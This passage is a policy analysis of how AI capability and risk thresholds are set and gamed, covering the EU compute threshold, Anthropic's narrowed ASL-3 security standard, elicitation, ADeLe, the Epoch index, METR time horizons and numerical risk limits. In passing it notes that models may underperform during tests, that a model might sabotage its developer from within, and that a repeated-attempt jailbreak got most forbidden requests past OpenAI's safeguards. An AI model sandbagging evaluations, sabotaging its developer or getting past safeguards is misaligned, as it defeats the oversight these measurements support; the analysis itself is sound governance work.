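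European research funding gives applicants more room to choose their own level. The EU brought TRLs into its research projects in 2012, and its Horizon 2020 programme used them to help decide eligibility. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces how the scale went through "various mutations" as it became a tool of innovation policy, and sets out the risks this created. EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, describes the level as self-declared and notes that it may differ between sectors.

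An applicant may want a high level for one grant and a low one for another. If a call for proposals is for projects that start at TRL 4, a team at TRL 3 has a reason to round up and a team at TRL 5 to round down. A European association of research organisations objects in *The TRL Scale as a R&I Policy Tool* that the scale also ignores feedback in innovation. For example, a failed field test may send engineers back to the laboratory, but a team that has promised its funder steady progress up the scale will be reluctant to report a fall. Applicants therefore have an opportunity to game the scale, but these examples don't show how many do.

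### Just below 10²⁵ operations

Once a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious dangers and reduce them, report major incidents, and protect the model against theft.

A developer can predict fairly well whether a model will cross the line. For most language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the line. Training it on 17 trillion tokens instead would take 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the line, and produce an almost equally capable model.

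Companies design products around numerical limits. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, based partly on how fast the chips exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. This was legal, and the US government tightened the rule a year later.

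No published study appears to have found AI models clustering just below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Such clustering would be hard to detect, because few models come near the threshold and many developers do not publish their figures. If outsiders' estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model they place at 8 × 10²⁴ could be anywhere from 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵. Clustering would also not prove that developers were deliberately staying below the threshold, since developers with similar budgets train models of similar size. A gap just above the threshold that appeared only after the EU announced it would be better evidence.

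The law also limits what a developer gains by staying below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, and the developer of a larger model can argue that it poses no such risk. The largest AI companies passed the threshold long ago, so mainly smaller developers are tempted to stay below it.

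### Anthropic's change to ASL-3

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers the protection of model weights against theft. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

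The main text still listed internal employees among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, and the exclusion was in a footnote. Anthropic still promised strong controls against employees without access to those systems, but the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic explained the change in its changelog. For its weapons threshold, it worried that large numbers of people might use an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For its threshold on automated research, the main worry was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft.

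Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, complained that Anthropic had quietly weakened its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. The company's reasoning is also incomplete, because a single thief who put the weights online would give many people a model without safeguards.

ASL-3 required less on 22 May than it had at the start of the month. Anthropic's reasons for the change would have been just as good months earlier, which supports the critics, but companies often discover what a requirement involves only when they have to carry it out. The public record does not show whether Anthropic would have failed the old version, so gaming is not proven.

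On 31 March, Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had developed models at the level below, arguing that this added needless complexity. It therefore no longer had to define the tests for ASL-4 before it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.

Other companies made their rules vaguer with less explanation. Stelling and colleagues found that an older version of Google DeepMind's framework described a model that sped up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020 to 2024, while the newer version referred only to "historical rates". xAI replaced several uses of "would" with "may", including in its plans for outside testing. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company might simplify its public document while improving its private practice, but outsiders cannot tell without a record of the reasons for the change.

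### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

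The version of Anthropic's policy in force from May 2025 had a similar clause. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

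The argument for such clauses is sensible. If criminals can already get the same help from an unguarded model, a careful company that withholds its product loses customers and prevents little harm. Stelling and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which notes that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage when competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Critics reply that such rules let standards fall together. Suppose company A releases an unguarded model, and B relaxes its own safeguards because its model adds little to the risk A has already created. C can then cite both A and B to justify doing the same. Each step may look small, but criminals end up with three models to choose from, and A has less reason to restore its safeguards because its rivals have relaxed theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this process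 but would not stop the rival from setting a very low standard.

No company appears to have announced that it has used such a clause. For now, these clauses are opportunities to lower a requirement, and OpenAI has promised to announce publicly if it uses its own, which would at least make that use visible.

### Weak tests without bad intentions

A company can get a lower level than its model's abilities warrant just by testing the model badly. To draw out a model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation, testers may rewrite instructions, give the model tools, train it not to refuse, or let it try a task many times.

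Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 20 per cent of its attempts, and the company's threshold is a success rate of 50 per cent. The model falls well below the threshold with one attempt, but with ten independent attempts it has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The higher figure is right for a hacker, who can see at once whether an attack has worked, but too high for a novice in a laboratory who gets ten different answers and can't tell which is correct.

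In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that some of its tests had not used basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or asking it to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. It also reported finishing one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. The delay broke the policy but probably gave a better measurement. Anthropic later extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because it had found that the old schedule made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

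Incentives can affect a score even if nobody intends it to be low. A team with a launch date will look for a mistake if a result is alarming, but may accept a reassuring result without checking it. Anthropic followed this pattern when it questioned only the employees whose survey answers implied that Opus 4.6 was near the research threshold. Models may also underperform during tests.

### Making levels harder to game

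Using outside assessors doesn't remove the pressure to inflate a level if companies choose and pay them, because companies can look for a lenient one. In Gujarat, India, a team of economists including Esther Duflo tested a different arrangement for pollution audits. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. Under the usual system, auditors had reported many factories as just below the legal limit when they were above it. The new arrangement made the reports more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution.

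The sponsors of CMMI, the CMM's successor, made several changes of this kind. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, from 2006 to 2007 the sponsors limited ratings to three years and barred companies from using their own employees as lead appraisers, though employees could still serve on the team in other roles. The institute that ran the scheme had to review each result before a company could advertise it, and defence contractors had to publish which projects the appraisers had examined. The Department of Defense also recommended looking at a supplier's profile across all process areas instead of one overall level. These measures addressed the abuses Koch had described, but Schaeffer and colleagues wrote too early to show whether suppliers then performed better.

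GAO's guide to readiness assessments likewise calls for independent review teams and verified information. Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016) quotes the guide's warning about managers "being forced to accept immature technologies". Independent review can therefore protect the people inside a project as well as the buyer.

AI companies have not gone as far. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues studied did not commit to internal audits of their risk management. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. Such a review could find that a required test had been skipped, but not that a test was too weak. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers for its Risk Reports, which makes it harder for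 managers to pick a lenient one.

Requiring a fixed amount of testing would make it harder for a company to stop early. Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation, but the company dropped the figure in 2024 because new research can make a specific method outdated. The revised policy required the company to match the effort it expected from real attackers, which is a better aim but harder for an outsider to check. A company could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum number of hours and attempts, doing more where necessary, and publishing the totals.

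Safety margins reduce the harm from manipulated scores more than they reduce the incentive to manipulate them. If safeguards begin well before a model becomes dangerous, a developer who lowers a score by a few points does little damage. But the point where safeguards begin becomes the new threshold, and developers can work to stay below that too. The margin also has to exist in practice, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin its policy required.

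Published reasons help outsiders judge a change but come too late to prevent it. People could argue about the ASL-3 revision because Anthropic had published both the old wording and its reasons for the new one. The company's policy required it to publish changes before they took effect, but set no minimum notice. If the policy had required six months' notice for weakening a rule but none for tightening one, Anthropic would have had to hold Opus 4 to the older security standard or delay the model's release.

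## Newer ways to measure AI capability and risk

A threshold on a poor scale will work badly even if no company can loosen it at the last minute, so researchers have tried to build better scales. Some replace a single level with a profile of many levels, and others replace levels with a continuous number. A separate proposal is to estimate the chance of harm directly instead of grading models.

### ADeLe's profiles

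ADeLe (annotated demand levels) rates test questions before it rates models. Each of its 18 written rubrics covers one kind of demand, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. A question gets a level on every rubric, from 0 for almost no demand up to 5, with 5+ for anything beyond the rubric's hardest example. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, for a total of 289,944 ratings. That is too many to rate by hand, so the project used a language model, GPT-4o, to apply the rubrics.

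Testers then calculate how often a model succeeds at each level of a demand. If a model solves most questions that need level 2 reasoning, half of those at level 3 and few at level 4, its reasoning level is about 3. Level 3 keeps its meaning when better models appear, because the rubric defines the levels without comparing models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents this as an answer to saturation, since researchers can add harder questions without changing the scale.

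The best evidence for the ratings is that they help to predict results on new tasks. The method estimates a model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 ratings and the model's record on other questions. The ADeLe Team measured how often the method gives a higher chance to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across 15 models, the scores averaged 0.82 (ranging from 0.78 to 0.88) for new questions from familiar tasks, and fell only slightly, to 0.80 (0.73 to 0.85), for questions from unfamiliar tasks.

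Good predictions don't show that a rating of 4 means what the rubric says. If GPT-4o had rated every question one level too high, the predictions would be equally good, because the method learns from whatever ratings it receives. Only a comparison with careful human raters can reveal such an error. Language models can be much harsher than people when they mark essays. The 15 models are also old. The ADeLe Team notes that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version of ADeLe, and has asked other researchers to help update it.

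The ratings can also be used to check benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the list of demands that each of 14 benchmarks was supposed to measure with the list of demands its questions actually made. The two lists matched best for SciBench, a set of university science problems, where 40 per cent of all the demands listed appeared on both. For nine of the 14, the lists had nothing in common. A company that bases a level on a benchmark's name may therefore be grading a different ability from the one it intends.

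### The OECD's indicators

The OECD published its own profile of AI capabilities in June 2025. Its nine scales cover abilities such as language, vision, problem solving and handling objects. Each scale has five levels, with human-like ability at the top. The ADeLe Team points out that experts assign these levels by judgment instead of calculating them from test results. The team considers its own method more robust but accepts that the OECD's is simpler and can be useful to policymakers.

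An education minister can quickly read nine levels and see that AI handles language better than objects. But as with technology readiness levels, another panel might assign different levels. Five-level scales are also coarse, so a model could improve a lot without moving up. And unlike ADeLe's ratings, the levels come with no method for predicting success on a particular task, so a wrong level is harder to detect.

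### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It uses an item response model that treats each benchmark as a single question. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

This is Rasch's formula with a slope, or discrimination, for each benchmark. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They had scores for a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but the overlaps between the models' benchmarks let them compare models that had none in common, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

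The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. The effect of a point on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, models at 140, 150 and 160 should score 50, 73 and 88 per cent. With a slope of 0.3, they should score 50, 95 and almost 100 per cent. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete, so one point corresponded to tasks about 15 per cent longer.

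Ho and colleagues tested the index against those task lengths, which they had not used to build it. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and checked it on the rest. The index explained 85 per cent of the variation in task length (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks. It is therefore a better general guide than most single tests.

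The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is plainly untrue and that they chose it for simplicity. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which inflates their scores on the index. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A law that set a threshold at 160 points would have to specify which edition of the index applies.

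Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. The cybersecurity index is the closest to a capability threshold because it includes many hacking benchmarks that the general index leaves out.

### Four axes instead of one

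A single index works especially badly for comparing models with people, because most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate science questions, while many models do the opposite. A 2026 extension of the index therefore estimates four abilities: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering the kinds of questions in older benchmarks. It also treats nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as extra test-takers.

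The four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than a single ability did, but the data were too sparse to identify them. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that a new release usually improves on the one before.

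Even then, four of the ten runs placed the groups of people differently. The best models of August 2026 were probably better than the average person at abstract puzzles in the other six runs, but still worse in these four. So a profile can depend on assumptions, as a single number can.

The extension also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, and Kujawski criticized averaging technology readiness levels for the same reason. The researchers tried a version in which a task requires all the abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge. That version might suit weapons development better, since one missing skill can stop a project.

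### Time horizons

METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The model itself may take much less time or much more.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR calculated the horizons it published up to May 2026. METR used 228 software tasks, ranging from looking up a fact to jobs that take many hours. Typically about four people tried each task, and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 per cent of tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate. It then fitted a curve for each model in which every doubling of the human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. The model's horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success.

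Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. METR had few long tasks, and for most of them it had estimated how long humans would take rather than measured it.

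*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), examines errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all tasks equally moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, but the blogger lacked the data to test whether it had.

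Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted held-out results better than METR's formula, mostly because it fitted models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes better.

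Human time still predicts difficulty well across the full set of METR's software tasks. But Nguyen and Fithian cite studies that found a much weaker relationship for understanding videos and for a broad range of paid work. Ordinary work also differs from METR's tasks, which are self-contained and clearly specified. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the blogger Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80 per cent success. The horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. This is stronger evidence against the extrapolations than against METR's own measurements, but it is also a reason not to treat a horizon as a forecast of what a model can do in an office.

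### Do the gaps mean anything?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis argued that scales like these can mostly only rank models, and that the size of the gaps between them comes from modelling choices. People use the scales to claim that progress has sped up or that one release was a bigger advance than another, but those claims require an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. A test that tracks an ability loosely is enough to rank models, but comparing the gaps between them requires a test that tracks it very closely.

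The size of the gaps between ECI scores depends on the S-shaped curve in its formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 per cent counts as two. Another S-shaped curve might fit the benchmark scores equally well but give different gaps. Lewis accepts that this would barely change the broad picture. He is more concerned that the formula assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, researchers would have to use something like Mokken scaling, which gives only a ranking.

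With time horizons, the problem is that the apparent size of an advance depends on whether it is counted in minutes or doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. That increase of 426 minutes was larger than all the progress from the invention of the computer to Opus 4.5, but it amounted to 1.3 doublings. The data don't determine which count measures capability. Lewis also suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady progress in AI would produce exponential growth in horizons.

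Agreement between two scales may prove little, because both can share the same distortion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, but notes that all three mainly cover programming and mathematics. Lewis suggests that newer tests, which came into use as reasoning models appeared, distinguish more sharply between strong models, which would make scores rise faster even if ability did not improve any faster.

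Time horizons partly avoid this argument because time is a natural unit, with a true zero and equal steps. An employer who pays by the hour knows roughly what a 16-hour task costs. Cotra considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. The claim that horizons double every 3.6 months is about the length of tasks, and it can be true whatever intelligence turns out to be. Lewis's argument applies when someone concludes from a doubling that AI has become twice as capable.

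An answer in hours is incomplete because the time a task takes depends on who does it. METR times skilled professionals, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers who do not know the project. METR's staff were about ten times as fast as such outsiders at maintaining METR's own code, so a task that takes a freelancer two hours could take a staff member 12 minutes.

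Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's published horizons matched a plain ability score, rescaled to the same range, more closely than they matched the corrected horizons. The published figures may therefore be ability scores expressed in hours.

Lewis's argument matters more for forecasts than for thresholds. A rule that requires safeguards for every model above an eight-hour horizon uses only the order of the models, and would cover the same ones if someone stretched the scale. But a company that wants to predict whether its next model will exceed that threshold, or decide how wide a safety margin to leave, has to know the size of the gaps between scores.

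### Limits on risk itself

Capability matters to a safety policy because it can lead to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes setting limits on how likely a given level of harm may be. For example, a regulator might require that releasing a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

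The main attraction of setting limits on risk is that risks in different fields are measured in the same units. A company with separate thresholds for biology and hacking may unknowingly accept a hundred times more danger in one than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also stops the company from deciding, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable, and it lets developers find cheaper ways to stay within the limit.

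Koessler and colleagues doubt that anyone can estimate these risks well enough yet. There have been few incidents to learn from, so estimates depend on risk models and expert opinion. AI companies know what their systems can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes that easy.

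For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on those thresholds for decisions about particular models. This keeps the decisions tied to harm without requiring developers to estimate the risk of catastrophe again for each release. But if the estimate behind a capability threshold is wrong, the threshold will be too high or too low.

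Better data would not settle what risk limit to choose. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people varied 100,000-fold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

### The comparison with nuclear safety

Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its numbers. They trace modern risk limits to the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which to accept. They accuse AI companies of doing both themselves, using undefined terms such as "large-scale catastrophe".

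Safety Integrity Levels are an example of a numerical standard. Engineers assign these levels to protective systems, such as an automatic shutdown.

| Safety Integrity Level | How often the system fails when needed | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

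If a chemical plant would explode once in ten years without protection, and the regulator accepts one explosion in 5,000 years, the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which requires level 2. These levels are ordered categories, like Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but each corresponds to a range of a measurable quantity, and each step up means a tenfold improvement. Levels can therefore be defined by numbers, provided someone can measure them.

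Engineers can establish how often a valve fails by testing it thousands of times. To be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time, they need about 3,000 tests without a failure. Testers can also try a chatbot's safeguards thousands of times, but attackers deliberately choose requests that might get through. A filter that blocks 99.95 per cent of ordinary dangerous requests would appear to reach level 3. With repeated attempts, the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak got most forbidden requests past OpenAI's safeguards. The same filter would not reach even level 1 against an attacker with a similar method.

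Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that safety depends on the use. Aviation authorities certify a particular type of aircraft against requirements for that type, rather than certifying vehicles in general. On this view, a general test of a language model cannot show that the model is safe for choosing military targets. The same point applies to the ECI, time horizons and any other measure of general ability.

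### How a probability can mislead more than a level

A probability with no data behind it can give a greater false sense of precision than a level such as "high", which is obviously a rough category. A figure like "0.02 per cent a year" looks like the result of counting. A reader may compare it with a limit of 0.03 per cent and conclude that the model is safe, although the true risk could easily be a hundred times greater.

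Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 300. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for estimates this far apart, is 1 in 10,000. The two averages differ by a factor of about 34, and a company that reports only one hides both its choice of average and the experts' disagreement.

Risk estimates remain uncertain even when the problem is broken into steps. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different steps of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, which makes it harder for one person to manipulate the total. Suppose the estimates for five steps are multiplied together, and each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the final figure could typically be about 12 times too high or too low. If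 all five experts make the same mistake, such as overrating written instructions, it could be wrong by a factor of 243.

Even nuclear engineers, who had component data, have been overconfident. A 1975 study for the US regulator put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, official reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

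An estimate avoids much of this problem if it is given as a range wide enough to reflect the uncertainty. Unlike the label "High", a range such as "between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000" lets readers see how little anyone knows about the risk.

### One model described in three ways

Suppose a company has tested a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons. All the figures below are invented.

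| Description | Result |
|---|---|
| Single level | High |
| Profile, from 0 to 5 | scientific knowledge 5, planning 4, solving laboratory problems 3, interpreting photographs 2 |
| Risk estimate, without safeguards | an extra yearly chance of catastrophe between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 |

The chief executive learns from the level that the company's policy requires its standard safeguards. She can act on that quickly, and outsiders can check whether the company did so. But she does not learn what the safeguards should block, or whether this model is more dangerous than the last one rated High.

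The profile helps engineers design the safeguards. Because the model is good at planning, they should focus their filters on requests for plans. The model interprets photographs poorly, so it will give little help to a novice who cannot describe a failed experiment in words. If the next version reaches level 4 on photographs, the company should repeat its laboratory trials, even if the model's overall level is still High. The profile does not show how many people would try to misuse the model.

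The risk estimate combines two guesses. The company thinks that between 1 and 20 groups a year would make a serious attempt, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success by between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the two low figures gives the bottom of the range, and multiplying the two high ones gives the top.

Suppose a regulator has set a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. The limit falls inside the range, so the chief executive cannot tell whether releasing the model without safeguards would be acceptable. But safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten would lower the top of the range to 1 in 10,000, so the model would meet the limit at every point in the range. She therefore knows how strong the safeguards must be, even though her estimate of the risk is uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

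That conclusion depends on the guess that there are 20 groups. If there were 200, the same safeguards could leave the risk at 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The company cannot count such groups itself, so the regulator should ask an intelligence agency to check the number before relying on the estimate.
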